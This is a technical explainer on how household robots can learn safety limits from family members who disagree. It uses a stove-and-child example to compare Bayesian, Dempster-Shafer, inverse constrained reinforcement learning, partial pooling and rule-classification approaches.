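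The evidence that Ana and Rosa agree is weaker than the figure of 3,860 suggests, because that figure compares hand-holding alone with the person alone, and both may matter. If each of the four combinations of person and hand-holding has its own rate, the probability of the data is 1/9 × 1/30 × 1/42 × 1/110, or 1 / 1,247,400. The shared conditional rule makes the data only 3.5 times as probable. The data are therefore strong evidence that hand-holding matters but weak evidence that the two women agree once it is taken into account. The shared rule is a sensible working assumption, to be dropped if later recordings go against it.

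The factor also shrinks if the builder found the condition by searching. If the program tried 20 conditions (such as day of the week or type of pan), all equally plausible beforehand, and only hand-holding fitted, the factor falls to about 190. That is still large, but with a smaller data set the same search could easily turn up a spurious condition. The calculation also assumes that the 29 occasions are independent, which they aren't if ten of them come from one Sunday lunch.

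Ana may also be reassured by the presence of a second adult rather than by the hand-holding, since there are usually two adults in the kitchen when she is cooking and somebody is holding the child's hand. Occasions when a second adult is present but not holding the child's hand would show which one matters to her. The comparison also doesn't cover distances below 0.8 m. With the hand held, Ana's limit might be 0.6 m and Rosa's 0.2 m, which would be a real disagreement that their shared rule doesn't capture.

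Rosa still breaks the rule in one recording, where she kept cooking when nobody was holding the child's hand. A learner that allows no exceptions would drop the whole ban because of that recording. Twice, somebody turned the burner off even though the child's hand was being held, but this doesn't break the rule, because a person may be more careful than it requires.

### Adding conditions to a rule

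A robot can make this kind of revision as it works. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) built a system for a robot that handles other people's belongings. When a person allows something that a rule forbids, the system looks for conditions that describe the exception but cover as few forbidden cases as possible, then subtracts that exception from the rule. It treats spoken rules with the same caution, because people leave out what is clear from context. For example, someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it.

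In simulations with 20 blocks and three owners, the robot had to learn rules such as not throwing away anything that somebody owned. It predicted 99.5% of permissions correctly when people had told it about every block and it knew the owners for certain. Accuracy fell to 78.7% when it had been told about only a quarter of the blocks, and to 76.1% when it was also unsure who owned what. Assuming that everything was allowed scored 58.3%. With little or noisy information, the learned rules often meant something quite different from the true ones, even though they predicted three-quarters of the permissions. A kitchen robot could similarly learn "unless it is Sunday" in place of "unless somebody is holding the child's hand", and nobody would notice the mistake until somebody held the child's hand on another day or the child's hand was free on a Sunday.

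Tan and colleagues also had to handle instructions that contradict a rule, where either the rule or the record of who owns the object could be wrong. Their program revises the rules if more than 10% of people's instructions conflict with them, and otherwise keeps the rules and updates its record of who owns what. They call this a heuristic, which they used because they lacked a principled prior. A similar threshold could help a builder catch recordings credited to the wrong person. Rosa's single exception is 3% of the 29 occasions, so the builder would check whose recording it was before changing the rule. But a fixed percentage is risky for rare situations, since a mistaken rule about hot oil might produce only one conflict a year.

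A robot can handle exceptions more exactly when people state them aloud. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a program that stores each person's statements separately and uses logical rules to combine statements from the same person. If Ana bans cooking while the child is within 1 m and later permits it when somebody is holding the child's hand, the permission becomes an exception to the ban. If she then repeats the general ban, this cancels the exception. When a ban and a permission only partly overlap, the ban applies where they overlap, whichever came first. The program also needs a default for matters nobody has mentioned. Olson and colleagues recommend "forbidden" for sensitive acts, which would suit using a stove.

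The method gave the right answer in all 1,536 artificial dialogues it was tested on. These were about sharing personal information and covered every type of conflict defined for the method, but real families speak less tidily. The method also can't weigh one person's rules against another's. Storing each person's rules separately is still an advantage here, because with a single shared list of statements, the method would confuse Ana changing her mind with Rosa contradicting her.

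### Storing thin or conflicting evidence

A single probability cannot show whether evidence is missing or conflicting. A robot might put the chance that cooking is allowed at 50% because nobody has told it anything, or because Ben has said yes and Ana has said no. Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability, distinguishes these cases by using an interval instead of a single number.

The robot divides a total weight of 1 among three sets of possible answers: "allowed", "forbidden" and "either". Weight on "either" represents not knowing. The interval for "allowed" runs from its belief, which is the weight on "allowed", to its plausibility, which is 1 minus the weight on "forbidden". With no evidence, the interval is [0, 1].

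Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, give each statement a weight of 0.9 and leave 0.1 on "either", because they never trust a speaker completely. If Ben says that cooking with the child at 0.7 m is fine, the interval for "allowed" becomes [0.9, 1]. If Ana then says that it is not, Dempster's rule multiplies every weight from one statement by every weight from the other:

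- allowed: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- forbidden: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- either: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- contradictory: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The rule discards the contradictory part and divides the rest by its total, 0.19. The new interval is [0.47, 0.53]. Its midpoint is 0.5, the same as before anyone spoke, but the interval is now narrow, which shows that the robot has plenty of conflicting evidence.

Olson and Forbus work through a similar case in which five sources disagree about eating on a bus. Two make it optional, two forbid it and one recommends it. The intervals for "optional" and "impermissible" are both [0.47, 0.48]. In their experiment, the program learned from 100 sentences that stated norms, mixed with 135 that did not. It extracted a norm from all 100, wrongly extracted one from four of the others, and then answered all 94 test questions correctly. The experiment tested how well the program reads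 sentences more than how well it handles disputes. Where training sentences conflicted, for example over whether one "can" or "should" eat in the kitchen, the test accepted the broader answer "permissible", which covers both.

Their program also stores what people do separately from what they approve of, so it does not treat "people sometimes steal" as evidence that stealing is allowed. A family robot needs the same separation so that it does not treat Ana's lapse while she was on the phone as permission.

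Dempster's rule treats every statement as an independent source, so one family member can outweigh another just by repeating themselves. If Ana says no four times and Ben says yes once, the belief in "forbidden" rises to 0.999, and the interval no longer shows that Ben disagrees. A builder can avoid this by combining statements only within one person and one circumstance, and then comparing the resulting intervals. The builder can also save the contradictory weight before the rule discards it. In the bus example that weight is 99.8% of the total, which shows the disagreement far more plainly than the final interval does. *Normalization and the Representation of Nonmonotonic Knowledge in the Theory of Evidence* (2013) traces a related problem to the step that discards this weight. Without conflict, new evidence only adds to what a system believes, but conflicting evidence can undo earlier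 conclusions.

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used belief intervals on a real humanoid robot, Pepper. They drove it through two bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens on a university campus, ten places in all. At each place, Pepper randomly chose up to three yes-or-no questions about whether an action, such as talking loudly, was permissible, and an experimenter typed the answers. Three questions took about ten seconds. A first "yes" gave the interval [1, 1] and a first "no" gave [0, 0]. Pepper learned, for instance, that talking loudly was acceptable only in kitchens. It never asked about walking in a library, so that entry stayed empty.

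The experimenter gave conflicting answers about talking quietly in a library, no in the first library and yes in the second, which moved the interval from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. But the two libraries may have had different rules. Because Pepper filed both under "library", a possible difference in circumstances became uncertainty about a single rule, much as Rosa's limit looks erratic to a robot that doesn't log hand-holding. The intervals also represent thin evidence badly, because one answer was enough for complete certainty. For a stove, Olson and Forbus's values of 0.9 and 0.1 are the safer starting point.

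### Constraints with a chosen confidence

Intervals work well for limits that people state, but most of a robot's evidence may be recorded demonstrations. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the builder choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The method then looks for a constraint that has at least that probability of being as strict as the true one or stricter. With fewer demonstrations, the constraint has to be stricter.

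The method works with the share of people who would judge a run safe. Since that share is unknown, it describes it with a beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertain proportions, and takes a cautious value from the lower end. A neural network sets the shape of the curve, but a simplified case shows the effect. Suppose all *n* recordings of a situation show people accepting it, and the prior is uniform. With 90% confidence, the true share is then at least

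0.1^(1/(n + 1))

With 4 recordings this is 63%, and with 20 it is 90%. If the robot continues cooking only when the figure exceeds 80%, it will turn the burner off after 4 favourable recordings and leave it on after 20. At 50% confidence, 4 recordings would give 87%, so the robot would leave the burner on.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and on two highway-driving tasks based on recordings of real drivers. With confidence set to 70%, the rate of violations in training fell below 30% for four of the five simulated robots. In a separate test on a simulated walking robot, with confidence at 80%, the rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the robot earned more reward with more demonstrations. Raising the confidence from 30% to 90% with a fixed set of demonstrations reduced both violations and reward. The method can also detect when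 there are too few demonstrations to reach a required level of performance, so the builder can collect more instead of accepting a looser limit.

The researchers found that 70–80% gave the best balance in their simulations, but that is far too low for a stove. At 80%, there may be a one-in-five chance that the limit is too loose, and a limit that is too loose can fail every evening. The method also assumes that one true constraint exists and that every demonstration obeys it. It can account for having few demonstrations from Rosa, but it can't detect that she and Ana want different things. A builder could run it separately for each person and circumstance, but some of those combinations would have little evidence.

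### When the robot should ask, and what

A question is worth asking when the remaining explanations call for different behaviour and more observation is unlikely to show which is right. The factor of 3.5 for Ana and Rosa is such a case. The robot needs one rule if they agree and two if they don't, but the dangerous situations that would show which are too rare and too undesirable to wait for. Until it has an answer, the robot should follow the stricter interpretation. If the child is already approaching, it should turn the burner off before asking.

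*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the latest evidence on timing. Its system uses smart glasses to share a person's view with a household robot, which asks about belongings, such as who owns a cup. The system lists the information the robot would need for future tasks and removes what it already has. It then scores each remaining gap from 0 to 2 on both relevance to the current activity and usefulness, and the robot asks about the gap with the highest product of the two scores.

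Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tidied objects in a simulated home under three arrangements. In one, they decided for themselves what to teach the robot. In another, the robot asked them questions after they had tidied, and in the third, it asked while they were tidying. They rated each arrangement from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more trouble.

| | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
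|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still lacks | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to reconstruct the situation | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Overall workload barely differed, and the differences in interruption could be due to chance. The clearest result is that people found it easier when the robot asked than when they had to guess what information it lacked. This supports asking Ana about hand-holding, because she may not realise the robot is missing that detail.

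The preference for questions during the task transfers less well. Nobody in the study was watching a child or a pan of hot oil, and an interruption at the stove can itself cause an accident. If the robot asks after dinner, the cook has to remember what happened, but the robot can make this easier by replaying a short clip. Hu and colleagues suggest keeping such cues for delayed questions. The scoring would also need to change, because multiplication gives zero to any question unrelated to the current activity, even one that is important for safety. The study supports claims about people's comfort but not about accuracy, because it did not measure whether the robot learned correct facts.

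The wording of the question also matters. *EgoAsk* asks about one gap at a time and avoids assuming the answer, so it would ask what a person usually drinks from a cup rather than why they use it only for water. Asking Rosa "Why do you let the child get so close?" would assume that she does this as a policy, when it may have been a slip, and would invite her to defend herself.

Robots also seem to learn better when they name what they are unsure about. Merker and colleagues had 12 people teach a robot arm to carry a mug. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the new demonstrations improved what it learned by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it asked for more demonstrations without explanation, or showed its current behaviour first, the result got worse by 0.018 and 0.016 respectively. The effect is small, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right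 feature, whereas a home robot might name the wrong one.

After dinner, with the clip of Rosa's one exception on the screen, the robot could ask:

- "Were you in charge of the stove here?" A "no" means that the recording belongs to somebody else.
- "Should I do the same next time?" If Rosa says no, the clip shows a slip or a lack of skill, and asking what went wrong will usually settle which.
- "Was anything here making it safe?" This may bring out a circumstance that the robot failed to log, such as a gate between the child and the stove.

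A person or program interpreting the answers should be allowed to reach no conclusion. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) uses a prompt that lists possible causes of a robot's failure. One version also includes the option that the cause "cannot be determined from the available observations". A builder can add the same option to the explanations for a puzzling recording, so that the program doesn't have to blame Rosa whenever the cameras missed something.

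None of these questions establishes a disagreement, because each concerns only one person's recording. For that, the robot has to put the same situation to both women, separately and in the same words: "The child is 0.7 m from a lit burner and nobody is holding the child's hand. Should I turn it off?" It should then repeat the question with somebody holding the child's hand. This also covers situations that never came up in anyone's recordings. (A question asked while two people are giving conflicting orders has another purpose, which is to decide whose order stands.)

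If the answers change with the hand-holding but not with the person, the conditional rule holds. If Ana says yes and Rosa says no about the same situation, they probably do disagree. Their answers are still worth checking again against what they do, since Rosa may just be more candid than Ana.

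## Learning a separate limit for each person

Suppose the robot has asked both parents about a child 0.7 m from a lit burner with nobody holding the child's hand. Ana would turn the burner off and Ben would not. They disagree about the same circumstance, so the robot has to learn a separate limit for each of them.

If each recording is labeled with the person who made it, the robot can keep one folder per person and use an ordinary single-teacher method on each folder. This stops Ben's recordings from loosening Ana's limit, as they do when everyone's recordings are pooled. But each folder is smaller than the pool, and someone who rarely cooks may have almost no recordings. Without labels, the robot must sort the recordings by person before it can learn anyone's limit.

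### Identifying the demonstrator

A home has few people, so identifying them is usually easier than sorting anonymous recordings. The simplest way is to have each person tap their name on a screen before they start, but several recent systems identify people automatically. *Homebot* (2026) describes a home assistant that turns a short speech clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that characterises the voice, and compares it with samples from each household member. The app in *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) collects five samples of 5 to 10 seconds from each user and stores only the extracted features, on the device itself. *HARMONI* (2026) presents a robot that also encodes faces, and *EgoMem* (2025) files each user's profile under one face embedding and one voice embedding.

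These systems personalise conversation, so they need to identify whoever is talking. A robot learning from a demonstration needs to identify whoever is in charge of the stove. Ana may be chatting while Ben silently steers the robot's arm, and a robot that relies on voices alone would attribute his recording to her.

There is little evidence on how well voice identification works in a noisy kitchen. Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *AFA*, tested it on five synthetic voices and identified the speaker correctly in all 50 test utterances. With so few utterances, the error rate could still be up to about 6% even for those five voices, and a real kitchen adds an extractor fan and relatives who sound alike. In another test, several users took turns with one assistant. Giving each user a separate memory raised the share of replies attributed to the right person from 35.7% to 61.3%, but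 many replies still did not fit the person asking. A robot should do better with limits if it stores each one as a number under a name instead of relying on a language model to recall it from past conversations.

In a few cases, recordings have to be sorted without names. The family may have made them before the robot could identify anyone, or may refuse face and voice recognition. Several people may share one account. A manufacturer may also want to learn from thousands of homes without collecting names.

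### What a wrong name costs

If the learner allows no exceptions, misfiling one of Ben's 0.5 m recordings in Ana's folder permanently cuts her limit from 1.0 m to 0.5 m. One of Ana's recordings in Ben's folder changes nothing, because his own already go lower. A misfiled demonstration can therefore loosen a limit but never tighten it. A misfiled correction has the opposite effect. One of Ana's stops in Ben's folder would tighten his limit or contradict his demonstrations.

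Even a low error rate makes a misfiled recording likely over time. Suppose identification is right 98% of the time, and every mistake about Ben puts his recording in Ana's folder. After 50 recordings by Ben, the chance that at least one is in her folder is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. A learner that averages would be less affected, since adding one recording at 0.5 m to nine at 1.0 m lowers the average by only 5 cm.

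A builder can reduce the danger by requiring more certainty about who made a recording when it would loosen someone's limit than when it would tighten it. If there is doubt, the recording can stay out of every folder until someone in the family confirms who made it.

### Sorting recordings without names

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes only one method for recordings that mix demonstrators with different constraints. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with an example from traffic. Trucks and cars keep different distances, but a dataset of vehicle movements may not record which vehicles are trucks.

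The builder chooses the number of types of demonstrator in advance, say two. The method gives each type its own policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and then repeats four steps:

1. It simulates runs with each type's current policy and trains a density model on them. This model estimates p(s, a | z), how often a demonstrator of type z is in situation s and takes action a.
2. It assigns each real recording to the type under which the whole recording is most probable.
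3. It updates a permissibility function for each type, φ(s, a | z), which is the probability that action a is safe in situation s for that type.
4. It updates each type's policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping to actions that φ rates as safe.

The process ends when the simulated runs match the recordings.

Step 2 sorts whole recordings rather than single moments because people with different limits behave alike most of the time. Suppose a recording has ten moments. In eight of them the child is more than 1 m away, where people of both types cook the same way, so those moments don't help tell the types apart. In the other two, the burner is on with the child 0.7 m away. If the density model gives each of these two moments a probability of 0.01 under the strict type and 0.10 under the lenient type, together they favour the lenient type by 10 × 10, or 100 to 1. With equal starting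 odds, the recording is 99% likely to belong to the lenient type. Using only one of these two moments would give 91%, and using only one of the other eight would give 50%.

Step 3 raises φ for what the demonstrators of a type did and lowers it for what that type's simulated policy did. At first, the strict type's simulated policy keeps frying with the child 0.7 m away. The strict demonstrators never do this in their recordings, so the strict type's φ falls for that behavior. The lenient group's recordings do include it, so φ stays high for that type.

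The policies in step 4 also have to stay distinct. Qiao and colleagues first added a reward for runs that the density model would assign to the correct type, but this made the policies too sensitive to the density model, which is unreliable early in training. So they instead pick the moment in each recording that is most typical of its own type and least typical of the others. Training then gives each policy a bonus for resembling its own type's moments. For the lenient type, one such moment would be when the burner is on with the child at 0.7 m.

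### Results in grids, simulated robots and traffic

Qiao and colleagues first tested their method on four 7-by-7 grids. Three grids had two types of demonstrator and one had three, and each type had its own forbidden squares. The two baselines that inferred a single constraint recovered the constraint of only one type. A baseline that sorted individual moments rather than whole runs often failed to reach the goal. The full method recovered each type's constraint and produced paths close to the demonstrators'.

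They then simulated four walking or swimming robots. Each came in two types, one moving forward and one backward, with opposing limits on where they could go. The table shows how often each type broke its own limit in testing, with the first type before the slash.

| Simulated robot | One constraint for everybody | Sorting by moment | Sorting by whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% / 50% | 25% / 93% | 0% / 0% |
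| Ant | 0% / 67% | 34% / 37% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 73% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 31% / 25% |

Sorting whole runs gave the lowest average violation rate for every robot, and Half-Cheetah and Ant had no violations. But the Swimmer's first type still broke its constraint in more than half of its runs, which would make the method useless at a stove. The boundaries for Swimmer and Walker were 0.01 and 0.1 units from zero, compared with 3 units for the other two robots, so small errors may have mattered more. They may also matter for Ana and Ben, whose limits are close together.

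A test on recordings from German motorways resembles the kitchen more closely. One type of driver kept at least 20 m from other cars and the other at least 40 m. In the behaviour the method learned, the first type always kept to its limit, but the second did so only most of the time. All the violations were therefore of the stricter limit, which matters most for safety. Qiao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

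The researchers also gave random wrong labels to 20% of the recordings in the first round of training. The method recovered because it sorts the recordings again in every round. A system that never updates its labels wouldn't recover. The test also doesn't cover systematic mistakes, such as Ben using Ana's account every Sunday.

A home robot could combine the two approaches by starting with the names it has and using the density model to flag recordings that look like someone else's. It should ask before reassigning them. If Ana relaxes her limit as the child grows older, her new recordings will look like Ben's, and a robot that reassigned them automatically would never learn that she had changed her mind.

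### Why types are not people

Sorting produces numbered groups, but each group isn't necessarily one person. If the robot doesn't log hand-holding, the clearest division in the family's recordings may be between evenings when somebody held the child's hand and evenings when nobody did. The method would then put some of Rosa's recordings in each group and learn two circumstances as if they were two people. A builder should look for circumstances missing from the logs before sorting by type. Even if the groups match people, somebody still has to tell the robot which group is Ana's.

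The number of types set in advance also affects safety. When Qiao and colleagues allowed only two types but there were really three, one type's constraint was wrong every time they repeated the experiment, and the violation rate was 33%. Allowing three groups for two real types caused no violations. Guessing too high is therefore safer, although in a home it also divides a small number of recordings among more groups.

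Sorting was probably easier with the simulated robots than it would be in a kitchen, because a robot that must stay on the left moves very differently from one that must stay on the right. Ben, however, accepts everything Ana allows, so if he cooks while the child stays 1.5 m away, the distance in the recording doesn't distinguish him from her. Putting that recording in the wrong group does little harm, since it contains almost no information about either limit. It matters more if Ana fails to notice the child at 0.6 m, because the sorter will probably put that recording in the lenient group. This protects her limit but hides a mistake she might want to know about.

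The method also assumes that only one person acts at a time, so it does not cover a dinner that Ana and Ben cook together. All its tests used virtual environments, as Liu and colleagues point out is true of most work in the field, though the motorway environment was built from real traffic data.

Later research hasn't closed these gaps. Shah and colleagues' method also sorts recordings, but only by preference, and it applies one shared constraint to everyone. No successor from 2025 or 2026 seems to have learned separate limits from a real household's mixed recordings.

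### Same boundary, different reactions

When a robot knows who is teaching it, it can learn that person's safety preferences from much less data. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) worked with a hand controller that pushes back when a drone nears an obstacle. The operator flies a session, watches a replay, and marks how hard the controller should have pushed at a few moments. The program fills in the values between those moments and adjusts its settings to match.

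It leaves the boundary around the obstacle alone and learns only how early and how strongly to react. If h is the distance left before the boundary, the controller starts to push when the operator's command would break this condition:

acceleration of h ≥ −k₁h − k₂ × (rate of change of h)

Each person has their own k₁ and k₂. If a child approaches a stove at a steady one metre a second, h has a rate of change of −1 and an acceleration of 0, so the reaction starts when h falls below k₂/k₁. With a shared boundary of 0.5 m, k₂ = 2 and k₁ = 5, the reaction starts 0.4 m before the boundary, when the child is 0.9 m from the stove. If k₁ is 10 instead, it starts when the child is 0.7 m from the stove.

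Ana and Ben could therefore turn the burner off at different distances while accepting the same boundary. Some families may prefer to agree on the boundary and personalise only the warning. Zhang and Tron's system only warns the operator, whose command still controls the drone, whereas a shield would override that command.

### Partial pooling for people with little data

Suppose the robot has seen Ana turn the burner off because of the child only twice, at an average distance of 1.0 m. Two observations are too few to rely on, but replacing them with the family average would bring back the pooled learner. Partial pooling is a standard statistical compromise. It estimates each person's limit as a weighted average of their own data and the household mean, and their own data count for more as they accumulate:

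estimate = (μ/τ² + nx̄/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

Here μ is the household mean and τ is the standard deviation of limits from person to person. The person has *n* observations with average x̄, and σ is the standard deviation of single observations around that person's own limit. Let μ be 0.8 m and both standard deviations 0.2 m. Then 1/τ² is 25 and, with two observations, n/σ² is 50, so the person's own data get two-thirds of the weight:

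- Ana, two observations averaging 1.0 m: (25 × 0.8 + 50 × 1.0) / 75 = 0.93 m
- Ben, two observations averaging 0.5 m: (25 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.5) / 75 = 0.60 m

Partial pooling reduces the typical error to about 12 cm, from 14 cm when each person's limit is estimated from their two observations alone. But it also moves everyone's estimate towards the middle, and errors in the two directions have different effects. Ben's true limit is 0.5 m, so an estimate of 0.60 m causes some needless stops. Ana's is 1.0 m, so with an estimate of 0.93 m the robot leaves the burner on at distances between 0.93 m and 1.0 m, where she would have turned it off.

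### A cautious bound and its price

One remedy is to use a distance that probably exceeds the person's limit. The uncertainty left in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√75, or 0.115 m. Adding 1.645 standard deviations to each estimate gives an upper 95% bound of 1.12 m for Ana and 0.79 m for Ben. Given the model and the data, there is only a 5% chance that each person's true limit is higher than their bound.

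The drawback is that the robot stops needlessly more often. Suppose the child comes near the stove 100 times, and each time the closest distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 m.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True limit | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| Estimate | 0.93 m | 0.60 m |
| Missed stops with the estimate | 3 | 0 |
| Needless stops with the estimate | 0 | 5 |
| Upper 95% bound | 1.12 m | 0.79 m |
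| Missed stops with the bound | 0 | 0 |
| Needless stops with the bound | 6 | 14 |

The extra caution affects Ben most. If the robot turns off his burner 14 extra times, it will annoy him, and he may start overriding it out of habit. More data reduce the problem. With ten observations at the same averages, the bounds fall to 1.08 m and 0.63 m, and Ben's needless stops fall to about 6. Subramanian and colleagues found the same trade-off between caution and reward in their simulations.

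The 95% is also an average over people. If the robot repeatedly collected two new observations from someone with Ana's limit of 1.0 m, the bound would be high enough about 90% of the time. This falls to 73% for someone with a limit of 1.2 m and is above 99% for Ben. People with the largest limits are protected least often because the household mean still pulls their bound down. A builder who wants at least 95% for everyone can also calculate a bound from each person's data alone and use the larger of the two. This would raise Ana's bound to 1.23 m and cause about 12 needless stops instead of 6.

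The builder also needs to choose τ, the assumed spread between people, carefully. Setting it to 0.1 m instead of 0.2 m lowers Ana's estimate to 0.87 m and her bound to 1.00 m, which leaves no margin. Three or four people are too few to measure the spread reliably, so it is safer to assume a wide one or estimate it from many homes. The household mean should also average only limits for the same circumstance. Including Rosa's 0.2 m for a child whose hand she is holding would lower everyone's limit for a child standing alone.

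These calculations treat each observation, such as the distance at which Ana turned the burner off, as a noisy reading of the limit. Many real observations are one-sided. If Ben stirs with the child at 0.7 m, his limit is 0.7 m or less, so treating 0.7 m as his limit can make the robot more cautious than he is. If Ana shouts "off!" when the child is 0.9 m away, her limit is above 0.9 m, so treating 0.9 m as her limit makes the robot too permissive. A more careful model would use each of these observations only as an upper or lower bound on *d*.

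### Newcomers and guests

For someone with no data, the estimate is the household mean of 0.8 m, and the upper 95% bound is 1.13 m. A visiting uncle therefore starts with a stricter limit than Ana's, but it loosens as the robot gets data from him. If he turns the burner off with the child at 0.5 m, his bound falls to 0.88 m, and if he does it again at the same distance, it falls to 0.79 m.

The robot must first detect that someone is new. *AFA* and *Human-Inspired Context-Selective Multimodal Memory for Social Robots* (2026) both describe systems that create a new user when no stored profile matches. If the robot fails to recognise Ana because she has a cold, it treats her as a stranger and uses the starting bound of 1.13 m, almost the same as her usual 1.12 m. If it mistakes a guest for Ben, it uses Ben's 0.79 m, even though the guest has never shown it a preferred limit. The software should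 therefore require a close match before it uses an existing profile. The robot in the second paper stores memories only for people who have volunteered their names. A guest who prefers not to give a name can keep the starting bound.

The same idea works for learners more complicated than a single distance. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, first learn a shared starting point from many related tasks and then adapt it to a new one. To find the new task's constraint, described by a set of numbers η, their method minimises

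misfit to the new demonstrations + (λ/2) × ‖η − ω‖²

where ω is the shared starting point and λ determines how strongly the method holds η to it. For a single distance with the figures used above, setting λ to 25 gives Ana's 0.93 m again, so partial pooling is a simple case of this.

Liu and Zhu tested the method on a physical drone that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. After training on 50 tasks, the drone received one demonstration for each of ten new tasks. It hit an obstacle in 2% of runs, compared with 16% when it learned from the single demonstration alone. The collision rate was 11% with a starting point trained to fit all the earlier demonstrations at once, so most of the benefit came from training the starting point to adapt.

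This is encouraging for guests, but the tasks differed in where the goal and obstacles were, not in what people considered safe. No home has 50 residents, so the starting point would have to come from other households. Liu and Zhu prove that their guarantee weakens as the new task becomes less like the training tasks. A starting point learned mostly from relaxed families could be wrong for an unusually cautious grandmother, and one demonstration might not be enough to correct it.

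The robot can learn more from a newcomer's few demonstrations by choosing which ones to ask for, as in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*. Unlike some earlier methods, this one doesn't need demonstrations that break the constraint, so the newcomer would never have to show the robot something unsafe.

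## Dividing rules into universal, household and personal

A robot that learns a separate limit for each person lets each person set that limit as low as they like. If an uncle spent a month frying with the child 0.1 m from the flame, the robot would learn a limit of 0.1 m for him, and the software would be working as intended. Fixing every rule in advance is no better, because the robot would then ignore the family's preferences even about when to vacuum.

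Builders can avoid both by dividing rules according to who can change them. A universal rule holds in every home, and no household member can switch it off. A household rule is one that a single household has adopted for everyone in it, such as no vacuuming after nine in the evening. A personal rule applies to one person, their belongings or tasks done for them, such as leaving Rosa's sewing basket alone. Builders have to justify this division because it takes some decisions away from the family. They also need a test for deciding which kind a given rule is.

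### The argument for dividing

Some harms, such as burns from hot oil, happen regardless of anyone's opinion. People can therefore be wrong about a safe distance, though not about which dipping sauce they prefer, and a robot that learns from them will learn their mistakes too.

The best reply is that Ana and Ben agree about burns but disagree about how much risk to accept to get dinner on time or to let a child learn what a stove is. Facts about how skin burns can't settle that. This is a reason not to set the same distance for every home, but the rule itself can still apply to every home, because both parents already accept that the burner must go off at some distance.

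People can also give different answers when the harm is the same. Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures*, surveyed 301 people in the US and 435 in China about 15 situations involving a home robot. Respondents rated each thing the robot might do from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one situation, the robot overhears that a dinner guest may be allergic to the dish. Americans gave "take no action" an average of 1.66, while the Chinese average was 4.21, slightly above the middle of the scale. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because food allergies are less common in Asia and people there take them less seriously. Respondents in both countries still preferred that the robot quietly tell its owner. But an allergic guest is in the same danger in either country, so the ratings reflect how familiar the danger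 is as well as how serious it is.

The argument's next premise is that homes are entitled to run their own affairs. The same survey shows how differently they might do so.

| Situation | What the robot does | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody asks about an outfit | Answers honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Answers tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| Somebody walks towards it on the wrong side of a hallway | Keeps to its own side | 2.65 | 3.34 |
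| | Moves over to accommodate them | 5.61 | 4.64 |
| It lacks payment details for the groceries | Asks the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Looks them up in past orders | 3.72 | 4.47 |

None of these answers is mistaken, and a manufacturer that built one of them into every robot would annoy many customers without making the robots safer. The figures are only a rough guide to cultural differences, since the Chinese respondents were younger than the Americans (30.9 years old on average, compared with 40.6) and more of them were women. The figures also compare only countries, and two homes on the same street may differ just as much.

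The problem with this premise is that a home contains several people, and not all of them have a say in its rules. When Ana and Ben decide how close the child may come to a flame, the child, who could be burned, has no vote. Guests have none either, and a grandmother who depends on her family for care may not feel free to object. A home's right to run its own affairs is therefore strongest where everyone affected can agree or refuse, as with the vacuuming, and weakest where the risk falls on someone who can't.

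A single list of rules with the same status fails because either anybody can edit it, so one person can delete the stove rule and leave the child unprotected, or nobody can, so Rosa can't even give the robot permission to tidy her own sewing basket. With enough conditions, such as "leave the basket alone unless Rosa agrees", one list could reproduce any division, but each rule would then have to include who may change it, so the rules would still be divided. Making the division explicit at least lets a builder find the rules that nobody can switch off and test them separately. The choice of three kinds is a convenience, and a large household might want more.

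### A test from child psychology

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking young children about broken rules. He and later collaborators, including Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana, found that children distinguish between kinds of rules very early, contrary to the leading theories of the time, which held that small children see all rules alike, as things adults enforce. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* summarises more than 100 studies in this tradition. Three-year-olds consider hitting wrong even if parents or teachers allow it, but they think calling a teacher by first name is fine if the teacher agrees.

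Social domain theory sorts rules into domains. Moral rules concern other people's welfare, fairness and rights. Conventional rules, such as those about forms of address, keep a group running smoothly and could have been different. Prudential rules protect the safety of the person who follows them. Personal matters, such as taste and privacy, mainly affect the person who decides them. *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments* (Turiel and Banas, 2020) describes the moral, conventional and personal domains as distinct systems of thought.

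The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes a test for moral rules that has two main questions. The researcher describes a child pushing another off a swing and asks whether this would still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it, and then whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country. The judgement is classed as moral if both answers are yes and conventional if both are no.

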